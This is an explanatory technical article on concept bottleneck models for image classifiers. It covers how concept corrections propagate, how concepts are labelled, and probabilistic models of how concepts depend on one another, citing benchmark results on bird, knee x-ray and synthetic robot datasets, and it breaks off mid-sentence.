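# Probabilistic concept models for explaining and correcting neural classifiers

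## How a classifier can predict through concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural classifier that works in two steps. It first predicts a set of properties with human names, called concepts, from an input such as a photograph. For a bird, these might include "yellow breast" and "black crown". It then predicts the class from the concepts alone. Each concept is usually either present or absent, and a person can check it by looking at the photograph. People can't check an ordinary image network this way, because it gets from the pixels to the species name through thousands of unnamed numbers.

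Systems of this kind recognised faces and animals as early as 2009, but end-to-end networks, which go straight from pixels to class, soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks and gave these systems their present name, often shortened to CBMs. Interest then grew quickly. The survey *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) covers two CBM papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

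### Three questions about one photograph

Suppose the photograph shows a Kentucky Warbler, a bird with a yellow breast and belly. Here x is the image, c is the list of concept values c₁, c₂ and so on, and y is the class. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes three things a user may want and expresses each as a conditional probability.

The user may want a class together with the concepts behind it. The probability of this joint prediction is p(c, y | x), where c is a full set of concept values, y is the species and x is the image.

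The user may also notice a mistake, such as the model marking "yellow breast" as absent. After setting it to present, the user wants the updated joint distribution over the other concepts, including those about the belly, and the label y, which is p(other concepts, y | x, c₁).

The remaining request is for the probability that a bird has a black crown, given that it is a Kentucky Warbler with a black bill. This is a conditional query, written p(c₂ | y, c₁), and it doesn't require a particular photograph. The answer describes associations in the model, and someone who knows birds can compare it with what warblers really look like.

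A joint distribution over images, concepts and classes assigns a probability to every combination of them. It would be enough to compute the prediction, the correction and the conditional query. The standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) fully provides the prediction but only part of the correction, and it has no direct way to compute the conditional query.

### From pixels to concepts to class

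A CBM is a composition of two functions, f(g(x)). The concept predictor g maps the image to k numbers, one per concept. The label predictor f maps those numbers to a class, so the image affects the output only through them. Koh and colleagues build a CBM by taking an existing network, resizing one layer to k units, and adding a training penalty that ties each unit to one concept. In their bird model, g is a large image network and f is a single linear layer, so f amounts to a table with one weight for each pair of concept and species.

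Each unit for a present-or-absent concept outputs a logit ℓ, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), turns the logit into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes about 0.88, and −3 becomes about 0.05.

Which of these numbers should f receive? A soft CBM passes on the logits or the probabilities. A hard CBM passes on only zeros and ones. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define the hard model's prediction as an average over all the concept combinations that the image might contain, each weighted by its probability:

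p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x), summed over every c.

With 112 concepts there are about 5 × 10³³ combinations, so in practice the program draws a sample of them.

Soft scores have two drawbacks. They can carry class information that is not in the concepts' labelled values, a problem called leakage. They also complicate corrections. A hard concept can be corrected by setting it to 0 or 1, but no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so Koh and colleagues use the 5th or 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data. Passing probabilities to f avoids this workaround, but it raised the class error of their joint bird model from 0.199 to 0.224. They suspect that the sigmoid's squashing makes the network harder to optimise.

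Hard concepts also reduce accuracy, though only slightly in recent measurements. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) found 67.3% class accuracy for a hard CBM and 67.5% for a soft one on CUB, the standard collection of bird photographs in this field. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the gap was a little wider, with 38.0% for the hard model and 39.3% for the soft one.

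### Three ways to train the two parts

Training needs triples of an image, its concept labels and its class. After training, the image is enough. Write L_C for the penalty on a concept prediction and L_Y for the penalty on a class prediction. For a present-or-absent concept, L_C is typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true value, so a yellow belly predicted at 0.9 costs about 0.1 and one predicted at 0.1 costs about 2.3. Koh and colleagues compare three schemes, each of which adds up its penalties over the training examples:

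- **Independent.** Fit g to minimise Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ). Separately, fit f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y), where c holds the true concept labels.
- **Sequential.** Fit g in the same way. Then fit f on what g actually outputs, minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- **Joint.** Fit both at once, minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), with λ greater than zero.

In independent training, the label predictor f trains on perfect concepts but receives imperfect ones in use. Sequential training removes this mismatch because f can adapt to the errors that the concept predictor g makes. Joint training also lets the concepts shift a little if that helps the class prediction, and the weight λ controls how far. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer. Koh and colleagues liken a very large λ to sequential training.

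### What Koh and colleagues found

Koh and colleagues tried the schemes on two tasks. The first was grading osteoarthritis in knee x-rays, using 36,369 observations of single knees from 4,172 patients. The target is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a scale radiologists use for severity, which they merged into four levels from 0 to 3. The ten concepts are findings that radiologists had also graded, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space at a given place in the knee. They dropped eight other findings because they were too rare. The second task was identifying bird species in CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. It used 112 concepts, which they labeled once per species instead of once per photograph.

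They treated the knee grades as numbers, so the knee columns below give root mean square error (RMSE), the typical size of an error. The bird columns give the share of wrong answers. Lower is better in all columns.

| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
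| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.093 (probe) |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee task, and two of the three CBMs did slightly better than the standard network. The sequential model matched the standard network with only about a quarter of the data. On the bird task, all three CBMs did worse than the standard network, which had a species error rate of 17.5%, compared with 19.9% for the joint CBM and about 24% for the other two. Joint training closed most of the gap without making the concept predictions less accurate on average.

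Why would squeezing an image through ten numbers ever help? Koh and colleagues offer a partial answer from a much simpler setting, linear regression with d input dimensions and k concepts. There, with plenty of data, the excess error of an independently trained bottleneck, divided by that of a direct regression, is at most

((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_Y² is the noise in the target and σ_C² the noise in the concepts. If there are a hundred input dimensions for each concept, and the concepts are ten times less noisy than the target, the ratio is about 0.1. So a bottleneck should pay off when the concepts are few and their labels are cleaner than the final label. Whether that explains the knee result is a guess, since neither network is linear.

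Koh and colleagues also tested what happens when the background misleads. They cut out the birds and pasted them onto new scenes so that each species always appeared against one kind of place in training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The standard network's error rose to 0.627, and that of the concept bottleneck models (CBMs) to between 0.48 and 0.50. Many species share a concept like "yellow breast", so the concept appeared against many backgrounds in training and was less likely to become tied to one. Koh and colleagues caution that other concepts, or another kind of shift, might bring no such benefit.

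These figures are from 2020, and later papers report quite different accuracies for "the CBM" on the same bird dataset. Koh and colleagues' joint model reached 80% class accuracy, while Xu and colleagues report 75.9% for their CBM, which uses a different image network, and Park's figures are near 67%. Models can therefore be compared reliably only within one paper.

### Looking for concepts afterwards

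The concept errors in the table's last row come from another approach, which looks for concepts inside a trained network without changing it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a classic version. A user collects pictures of stripes and some random pictures, and trains a linear classifier, or probe, to separate the two by the network's internal activations. The direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary then represents "striped". The method reports the share of zebra pictures for which moving the activations a small step in that direction raises the "zebra" score. The user can choose the concept after the network is trained, with as few as 30 pictures, whereas a CBM needs its concepts, and usually labels for them, before training starts.

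It is hard to know that the direction means "striped". Probes on Koh and colleagues' standard bird network got 9.3% of concept values wrong, three times the CBMs' rate. On average, about nine in ten concept values are "absent", so a predictor that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about a tenth of the time. The probes did find many of the concepts that were present, but fewer than the CBMs did. Even a good score can mislead. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object without any pictures of the object, using only pictures that an ordinary probe had wrongly accepted. These probes still reached 74% accuracy, against 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Much of what a probe detects may therefore be other things that tend to appear with the concept.

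A direction that detects a concept may also have little effect on the output. Koh and colleagues objected in 2020 that users of methods based on such directions cannot cleanly change one concept and see how the prediction changes. This objection is now somewhat weaker, because *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that restricting probes to directions with a large downstream effect made them much better at steering a model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Sparse autoencoders break activations into many features, few of which are active at once, and find these features before anyone has named them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing guarantees the features match human concepts, and tests for a match with pairs of synthetic images that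 differ in a single attribute. A CBM is built to predict the class from named units, but whether each unit matches its name still needs testing.

### Why a correction stays where it is

When the user corrects the warbler's wrongly predicted breast by setting "yellow breast" to present, f recalculates and Kentucky Warbler becomes more probable, but the predicted probability of a yellow belly does not change. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna et al., 2024) gives a similar example, in which setting a yellow warbler's primary colour to yellow in a standard CBM does not change the prediction for "yellow crown".

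The reason is the form of the concept predictor. As Park writes it out, a standard CBM treats the probability of a whole set of concepts as a plain product:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x) × … × p(c_K | x).

In other words, the concepts are independent given the image. Now condition on the first one. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(c₂ | x, c₁) = p(c₁, c₂ | x) / p(c₁ | x) = p(c₁ | x) p(c₂ | x) / p(c₁ | x) = p(c₂ | x).

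The correction cancels out, and more training data would not change this, because the product form cannot represent the fact that yellow breasts and yellow bellies go together.

An invented example shows what is lost. Suppose the concept predictor gives "yellow breast" a probability of 0.40 and "yellow belly" 0.45 for a blurred photograph. A joint distribution could match both probabilities and also capture the link between the concepts, with 0.38 for both yellow, 0.02 for only the breast, 0.07 for only the belly and 0.53 for neither. Once the user confirms the yellow breast, the joint model raises the belly's probability to 0.38/0.40, or 0.95, which researchers call propagating the correction. In the standard CBM, the belly's probability stays at 0.45, so the user has to correct it by hand, and then perhaps the throat.

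Concept predictions can still be correlated across photographs under the independence assumption. A picture of a yellow bird will usually raise the scores for both a yellow breast and a yellow belly, because both come from the same pixels. When the image leaves almost no doubt about any concept, the assumption does little harm, since a correction to one concept would have little to update in the others. The harm occurs when the image is ambiguous, which is also when people have the most reason to intervene.

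Treating concepts as independent causes problems even before anyone corrects a concept. Havasi and colleagues use the example of "fur" and "scales", which exclude each other. If the concept predictor gives each a probability of 0.5, multiplying them as if they were independent gives a probability of 0.25 to an animal with both and 0.25 to an animal with neither. A hard CBM then passes these impossible combinations to its label predictor.

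Xu and colleagues report that a CBM on CUB predicted 96.4% of individual concepts correctly and got all 112 right on 36.4% of the photographs. If the errors had been independent across photographs and concepts, the second figure would have been under 2%. The errors are therefore concentrated in some photographs, as they would be if the network mistook one species for a similar one and got a whole block of attributes wrong. This does not by itself refute independence given the image, because some photographs are harder than others. But a user who finds one wrong concept has good reason to suspect more, and the standard CBM does not use that information.

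The product form also doesn't help with the conditional query. The label predictor gives p(y | c), the probability of a class given the concepts, but the query about the black crown goes from class to concept and involves no image. A user could run the CBM over many warbler photographs and count its concept predictions, but this is a separate calculation whose answer depends on the photographs.

### Changing a concept in the model and in the world

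An intervention sets a concept to a chosen value inside the model, and a correction is an intervention that sets it to the true value. In the study of causes, "intervention" means acting on the world, but Koh and colleagues change only the model's predicted concept and make no claim about changing the concept in reality. In their example, swelling accompanies severe arthritis but does not cause it. Causing swelling in someone's knee would then not give that person arthritis, but correcting the model's value for "swelling" can still improve its prediction, because swelling is a sign of the disease.

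Users may mistake an explanation for advice. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores et al., 2025) describes a model that bases a lung cancer diagnosis on the concepts "smoker" and "cough". Both are useful evidence, but a user who read the explanation causally might conclude that treating the cough lowers the risk of cancer. The paper proposes models whose concepts follow a causal graph, which the standard CBM lacks. Havasi and colleagues limit their corrections to the statistical setting, without speculating about what would have happened otherwise.

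The distinction between changing a bird and learning a fact about it also determines when propagation makes sense. Learning that a bird's breast is yellow should raise the probability that its belly is yellow, whereas painting the breast yellow would not affect the belly. A user's correction supplies a fact about the bird without changing it, so the model should condition on that fact. Predicting the effects of changing the bird requires a causal model, which a joint distribution over concepts does not provide, however accurate it is.

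Even inside the model, an intervention may change more than the intended concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that training makes each unit predict its concept but does not stop it from carrying other information. Resetting the unit for "yellow breast" therefore also erases any other information it carried.

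## Choosing and labelling the concepts

Someone has to choose the concepts before training, and the training images then need labels for them. Knab and colleagues treat these as two decisions, since a sensible list of concepts can still have poor labels. Labelling is usually the more expensive step. For CUB, crowdworkers judged 312 attributes in every photograph, giving about 3.7 million answers.

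Labels can come from several places, which differ in what they cost and in what a user can do with the finished model.

| Source of labels | Cost | What it allows later |
|---|---|---|
| Experts label each image | One expert judgement per concept per image | Corrections that state facts about this particular image |
| One label per class | One value per concept per class | Corrections that state facts about the class |
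| Example images from another dataset | About 50 pairs of images per concept | Adding concepts to a network that is already trained |
| A language model writes the concepts and an image-text model scores them | Computing time | Thousands of concepts, but corrections may do harm |

### One set of labels per species

Koh and colleagues got from the raw CUB answers to their 112 concepts in three steps:

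1. They started with the raw labels, in which a single crowdworker, not a bird expert, had judged each attribute of each photograph.
2. They took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph received it.
3. They kept the attributes that were present in at least 10 species after the vote, which left 112 of the 312.

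The vote removes a lot of noise, such as one crowdworker calling a belly red and another calling it rufous, a reddish brown. It also removes real differences between images of the same species, since males and females can look different, young birds can differ from adults, and a branch may hide the belly. After the vote, every Kentucky Warbler has the same 112 values, and the dataset contains at most 200 different concept vectors.

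When Koh and colleagues simulated a user's corrections, they used the concept values for the bird's species, except that they set concepts to absent if the dataset marked the relevant part of the bird as not visible. A simulated user who corrects one concept after another therefore comes close to giving the model the species label.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) instead trained a CBM on the raw labels for 25 of the species. In a single training run, correcting every attribute raised its accuracy from 39.6% to only 70.6%. Crowdworkers' mistakes and real variety among the birds could both limit the corrected accuracy, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The issue affects much of the field, because 72 of the 123 papers reviewed in *Measuring What Matters* used CUB.

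### Separate labels for each x-ray

In the knee data, two x-rays with the same grade can have different findings. A radiologist who corrects "bone spurs" therefore gives the model information about that knee that the grade alone does not. Such labels take specialists' time, so even in this dataset only one radiologist read each finding, except for the narrowing of the joint space. Two radiologists read that and the overall grade, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements.

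Even carefully labelled concepts may be too few for the task. A concept set is complete if, once the concepts are known, the image adds no information about the class, which Knab and colleagues write as y ⊥ x | c. The knee findings were incomplete for the original five grades because they could not separate most grade 0 x-rays from grade 1 x-rays. Koh and colleagues changed the task to fit the concepts by merging those two grades.

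### Borrowed and machine-written concepts

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) start from an already trained network. Like Kim and colleagues, they fit a probe for each concept, using 50 pairs of images that can come from a different dataset. An image's score for a concept is its position along the probe's direction. A sparse linear layer, in which most weights are zero, maps the scores to a class. On CUB, a standard CBM needed 20 times as many annotations to perform about as well.

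How well this works depends on the concepts. For skin lesions, a concept model with eight borrowed concepts nearly matched the original network, with a 0.947 chance of ranking a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, against 0.963 for the network. On CIFAR-100, a concept model with 170 borrowed concepts reached 52.0% accuracy, against 70.1% for the original network.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried two remedies. They first took concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers", and represented them with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. This raised accuracy to 60.0% without any concept labels. They also tried adding a second linear layer from the activations directly to the class, which reached 68.0% with the ConceptNet concepts. Because this layer bypasses the concepts, they no longer account for the whole prediction.

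These models also let people edit a class's rule for every image at once. In a user study, 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers edited models trained on misleading pictures, such as a set in which every keyboard appeared with a cat. They saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and deleted those that seemed irrelevant, which took 34 seconds per model on average. Accuracy on that class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, compared with 82.4% after fine-tuning on pictures without the misleading pattern.

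Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated nearly every step of choosing and labelling concepts. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the features that matter most for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then removed phrases longer than 30 characters, near-copies of a class name or of another concept, and concepts that CLIP did not find in the training images. Removing near-copies of class names prevents explanations such as "this is a cat because it is a cat".

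Next, CLIP scores every training image for every remaining concept. A linear layer on top of an existing network learns to follow those scores, one unit per concept. Let q be the list of a unit's outputs over the training images and p the list of CLIP's scores, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximises

sim(p, q) = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖),

where the cubes apply to each entry and give most of the weight to the images that match the concept best. The method discards a concept if this similarity is below 0.45 on held-out images. A sparse final layer then uses about 25 to 35 concepts per class.

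A full run took at most 20 hours on one graphics processor. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, the model used 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0% accuracy, against 76.1% for the standard network. On CUB it reached 74.3%, against 76.7%, without using any of the dataset's concept labels.

Some errors remained because no concept on the list could separate two classes. For instance, two kinds of snake may differ only in fine patterns that are hard to describe. Oikarinen and colleagues still recommend human labels for specialised data such as medical images, where CLIP is weaker.

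### Robots with unfamiliar feet

With real photographs, it is hard to know whether a model failed because of its design or because of its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues built an artificial task in which they knew the true rule. The model sees a small picture of a robot and must decide whether it is a "Glorp" or a "Drent". The probability of a Glorp is σ(4.2s), where each feature below counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

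s = 6 × (closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × pointy feet − 3 × knees − 2 × elbows − 16.5.

A robot with two of the five features in brackets, and no knees or elbows, scores 3.5 with pointy feet and −4.5 with flat ones, so its type depends on its feet. Someone who knew every feature would identify a robot's type correctly 99% of the time.

Feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat. The training pictures show only six of them and the test pictures show all ten equally often, so 40% of the test robots have feet of an unfamiliar shape. Skirzyński and colleagues compared five concept sets:

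- **Oracle:** seven concepts from the true rule, including "pointy feet". Elbows affect the type but are not a concept in any of the sets built from the robots' parts.
- **Discovered:** twelve concepts that a person might list after seeing the training pictures, with one concept for each of the six familiar foot shapes in place of "pointy feet".
- **Machine-labelled:** the same twelve, with labels from CLIP.
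- **Written by a language model:** twelve concepts from Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- **CLIP words:** twelve single words that CLIP ranked.

They tested a standard CBM and three other designs. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a learned vector, and ProbCBM represents it by a Gaussian distribution over vectors. The third is Xu and colleagues' energy-based model (ECBM). For the three automated concept sets, they used Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free model as the CBM.

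The program asked for corrections only when they were likely enough to change the predicted type. The table gives accuracy in percent when every correction is true and up to one, up to three, or all concepts are corrected for each robot the program selected. An ordinary network reached 88%.

| Concept set | Model | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | CBM | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
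| Oracle | CEM | 84.2 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 89.2 |
| Oracle | ProbCBM | 86.8 | 87.2 | 88.2 | 90.2 |
| Oracle | ECBM | 87.3 | 85.0 | 85.4 | 91.0 |
| Discovered | CBM | 77.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| Discovered | CEM | 85.8 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Discovered | ProbCBM | 86.1 | 84.7 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| Discovered | ECBM | 74.0 | 72.5 | 74.5 | 84.3 |
| Machine-labelled | CBM | 71.9 | 60.8 | 57.3 | 53.6 |
| Written by a language model | CBM | 72.7 | 66.6 | 64.3 | 64.1 |
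| CLIP words | CBM | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.6 | 68.4 |

With the oracle concepts, a single correction made the CBM more accurate than the ordinary network. That correction was often to the knees, which the concept predictor could not predict reliably from such small pictures. With the discovered concepts, no design did significantly better than the ordinary network, even after every correction. When a robot has unfamiliar feet, all six foot concepts are absent whether the feet are pointy or flat, so the user has nothing to correct. The fully corrected CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

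The other three designs let some image information past the listed concepts, so they could in principle have recovered the foot shape, but each failed for a different reason. In the CEM, the concept vectors contained the information, but the label predictor could not use it. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet distinguished pointy from flat feet with 99% accuracy using the concept vectors, while probes trained on familiar feet scored between 30% and 90% on the unfamiliar ones.

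In ProbCBM, a correction replaces the vector computed from the image with a stored "present" or "absent" vector. When the concept predictor can't recognise a concept, those two stored vectors are almost identical, so the correction removes image information and adds little. The ECBM uses one encoding of the image for both the concepts and the class, and learning the incomplete concepts made that encoding worse for predicting the class. Trained without the concept terms, the ECBM was 8 points more accurate before any correction.

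With automated concepts, correcting concepts to their true values made the CBM less accurate. The CEM's accuracy stayed near 84% or 85% throughout, while ProbCBM and the ECBM lost accuracy once all concepts were corrected. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the losses to leakage, which a later section covers.

Real data showed the same problem. On Derm7pt, a set of skin images with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, correcting every concept raised a CBM from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free model went from 69.7% to 68.8%, after dropping to 60.0% along the way. On the 25 bird species, the label-free model started at 84.8%, far above the CBM with raw human labels, but fell to 44.5% after the corrections. It might be a reasonable choice for someone who only wants predictions, but not for someone who plans to correct its concepts.

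Corrections can also be wrong. A simulated expert and a language model were each right about 80% of the time on the oracle and discovered concepts. The expert's answers gave the CBM 42% of the accuracy gain it got from perfect corrections, while the language model's gave it only 11%. The language model was right just half the time about knees, which needed correcting most often.

### When some labels are missing

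A cheaper option is to label only some of the concepts in each image. During training, the program then leaves the missing labels out of the concept penalty. Park removed labels at random and compared several models, including two that link the concepts, as the next section explains. One is the latent class model (LC-CBM) and the other a stochastic CBM (SCBM) that fits separate links for each image. On CUB, class accuracy in percent before any correction was:

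| Labels removed | Hard CBM | SCBM | LC-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| 30% | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.9 |
| 50% | 66.7 | 69.1 | 70.8 |
| 70% | 65.5 | 67.3 | 65.6 |

The hard CBM lost less than two points when 70% of its labels were removed. The majority vote probably helps, because CUB's roughly 24 training photographs per species all have the same concept values, so about seven copies of each label remain on average. At that level of removal, the LC-CBM's lead over the hard CBM had almost disappeared, and the SCBM was ahead of both. On CIFAR-100, also with 70% removed, both versions of the SCBM that Park tested beat the LC-CBM in accuracy averaged over a series of corrections.

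Park also tried much sparser labels, all from CLIP. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the LC-CBM led before any correction even with 3% of the labels, but after 50 corrections the plain hard CBM led by 88.5% to 87.5%. On CIFAR-100 with 10% of the labels, the label-free model started highest, at 63.4% against 60.9% for the LC-CBM. Fifty corrections lowered it to 60.8% and raised the LC-CBM to 62.6%. These corrections used CLIP's labels as the "true" values, so the results show how the models respond to those labels, which a person looking at the picture might dispute.

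Labels rarely go missing purely at random. Skirzyński and colleagues' benchmark can also make a label more likely to be missing when the concept is present. Suppose 10% of images have a concept, and its label is missing for 60% of those images and 20% of the rest. The concept is then present in about 5% of the images that still have a label, so a model trained on them would learn roughly half the true rate. Park's experiments do not cover this case.

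### Checks before training

Completeness is the easiest property to test, by fitting the label predictor to the true concept labels, without any images, and measuring its accuracy on held-out examples. If the predictor does worse than an ordinary network, better concept prediction alone is unlikely to close the gap. A second test is to look for examples that share every concept value but differ in class, as most knees of grades 0 and 1 did. The robots' foot concepts would have passed both tests on the training pictures, since they describe all six familiar shapes. The held-out examples should therefore come from the conditions in which people will use the model.

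Two people can measure label noise by labelling the same sample independently and comparing their answers. Noise is hard to measure without a second reading, and Skirzyński and colleagues report that they could not check the knee labels for it. For labels from CLIP, one person carefully checking a few hundred images would be enough to show which concepts CLIP gets wrong.

The last step is to count how many different concept vectors occur within each class. If every class has just one, the concepts act as a code for the class, and a user's correction may contradict the photograph. The correct answer to the conditional query about a Kentucky Warbler's black crown is then exactly 0 or 1, because majority voting fixed that label for the whole class before training.

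## Modelling how concepts depend on one another

CUB's 112 concepts have too many possible combinations for a program to store a separate probability for each, so researchers use formulas that need far fewer numbers. In a normalised model, the probabilities add up to 1 over all the combinations. The energy-based ECBM never computes that total.

Such a model can also improve predictions that nobody corrects, because it gives less weight to unlikely combinations. In the invented example of the blurred photograph, the probability that only one of the breast and belly is yellow is 0.09, but the product form gives 0.49.

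### Predicting one concept after another

Havasi and colleagues put the concepts in a fixed order and let each prediction use the earlier ones. Their model is called an autoregressive CBM, and its formula is the chain rule of probability:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_K | x, c₁, …, c_{K−1}).

For the blurred photograph, the first factor gives "yellow breast" a probability of 0.40. The second gives "yellow belly" a probability of 0.95 if the breast is yellow and 0.12 if it isn't. Multiplying the factors gives all four joint probabilities. The chain rule holds for every distribution and every order of the concepts, so only the small networks that compute the factors limit which distributions the model can represent.

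On CUB, each concept has its own two-layer network with 50 hidden units. It takes the image network's output and the values of all earlier concepts. Training minimises

−Σₖ log p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁),

using the true values of the earlier concepts. The label predictor trains separately on true concept labels. To classify a photograph, the program samples the first concept, passes the result to the second network, and continues to the 112th. It does this 200 times and averages the class predictions.

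Havasi and colleagues compared this autoregressive model with a hard CBM on CUB and on hospital records, where the task was to predict a patient's early warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". On CUB, the autoregressive model got all 112 concepts right for 81.4% of photographs, against 68.0% for the hard CBM, and its class accuracy was 81.7%, against 79.5%. On the hospital records, it got all the concepts right in 41.0% of cases, against 38.7%, and its class accuracy was 48.5%, against 46.6%. Its two CUB figures are almost equal, probably because all photographs of a species share one set of concept labels, so getting every concept right is nearly the same as recognising the species. The autoregressive model also trained on CUB for 200 passes through the data, against 150 for the hard CBM, which may explain part of its lead.

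A training pass took 83 seconds instead of 51 on CUB, and 173 instead of 27 on the hospital records, where the rest of the network is small. Sampling slows the model more. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the autoregressive model took 15 times as long as a hard CBM to process the CUB test set. They trained its two parts separately because joint training would need such samples at every step. Park also describes training as sequential, but the factors can be computed in parallel when the earlier concepts take their true values, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues measured the same training time per pass as for a hard CBM.

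### A Gaussian on the logits

The stochastic CBM (SCBM) of Vandenhirtz and colleagues needs no order. Its network predicts a mean logit for each concept, μ(x), and a covariance matrix, Σ(x), which describes how the logits vary together. The model draws a whole vector of logits η from this Gaussian and then draws each concept separately:

η ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)), and cᵢ = 1 with probability σ(ηᵢ).

The probability of a full set of concepts is therefore an average over all possible logits:

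p(c | x) = ∫ ∏ᵢ p(cᵢ | ηᵢ) N(η; μ(x), Σ(x)) dη.

This integral has no closed form, so the program draws M logit vectors and averages over them. Suppose three draws give the breast and belly the logits (2, 1.5), (−2, −1) and (−3, −3). The probability that both are yellow is 0.72 in the first draw, 0.03 in the second and 0.002 in the third, or 0.25 on average. Averaging each concept's probability first and then multiplying would give 0.13, because that ignores how the two logits rise and fall together.

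Each draw has the form η = μ(x) + L(x)ε, where ε is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and L is a triangular matrix with LLᵀ = Σ. The network outputs L directly. This guarantees a valid covariance matrix and lets training adjust μ and L through the samples. The loss has three parts:

−log [(1/M) Σₘ p(c | η⁽ᵐ⁾)] + λ₁ L_Y + λ₂ Σ_{i≠j} |(Σ⁻¹)ᵢⱼ|.

The first part is the estimated concept loss. The second is the class loss, computed from the average prediction over sampled concept vectors of zeros and ones. These samples have no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth approximation instead.

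The last part penalises the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix. A zero entry means that two logits are independent once all the others are fixed, so the penalty favours models with few direct links. Vandenhirtz and colleagues print this term without absolute value signs, which would let large negative entries lower the loss, but they took the idea from the graphical lasso, which penalises absolute values.

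The covariance can be global, with one matrix shared by all images, or per-image. A global matrix starts from the covariance estimated on the training data, and a user can view it as a chart of which concepts go together. The per-image version can link concepts differently in different photographs. Vandenhirtz and colleagues recommend it by default, though it overfitted slightly when they removed the penalty.

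A Gaussian over the logits captures only pairwise links between concepts. If no two logits are correlated, all the concepts are independent, so the model cannot represent three concepts that are linked even though every pair looks unrelated. For example, a marking might appear only when exactly one of two others does, with each of those two independently present half the time. Vandenhirtz and colleagues consider this restriction useful in practice because it reduces overfitting. Strong links also require widely spread logits, because each concept is finally sampled separately, which adds independent noise.

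### Adding a covariance to a finished model

In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) model dependencies between concepts in an already trained CBM without retraining it. They freeze the CBM, use its logits as the Gaussian's means, and train only a new layer that outputs the covariance, using the same loss as for an SCBM.

On CUB, adding a global covariance to a trained CBM raised class accuracy from 67.4% to 68.4%, while an SCBM trained from scratch with a global covariance reached 65.5%. With per-image covariances, the post-hoc model and the full SCBM performed about equally, at 68.7% and 68.6%. Training the global covariance took 740 seconds, compared with 8,134 for the full SCBM. But training the original CBM took 7,204 seconds, so the method saves much time only for people who already have one.

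Hoffmann and colleagues also tried a second way of training the new layer, meant to make the covariance more useful for corrections. For each photograph, the program repeatedly picks a random 20% of the concepts, sets them to their true values and then computes the loss. This training took 14,084 seconds, longer than training an SCBM from scratch, and accuracy without corrections was 68.2%.

Switching the covariance off restores the original model's predictions exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that this could matter in healthcare, where a regulator may have approved the original model. Switching the covariance on changes predictions even before any correction, because the spread of the logits moves probabilities towards 0.5. A logit fixed at 2 gives a probability of 0.88, but a logit with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 gives just under 0.8. The only evidence for the method so far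 comes from CUB.

### A mixture of typical birds

The latent class model (LC-CBM) explains dependence through types. It sorts images softly into K latent classes, which are separate from the species and have no labels. Each latent class has a typical set of concepts, and the concepts are independent within it. Park writes the distribution as

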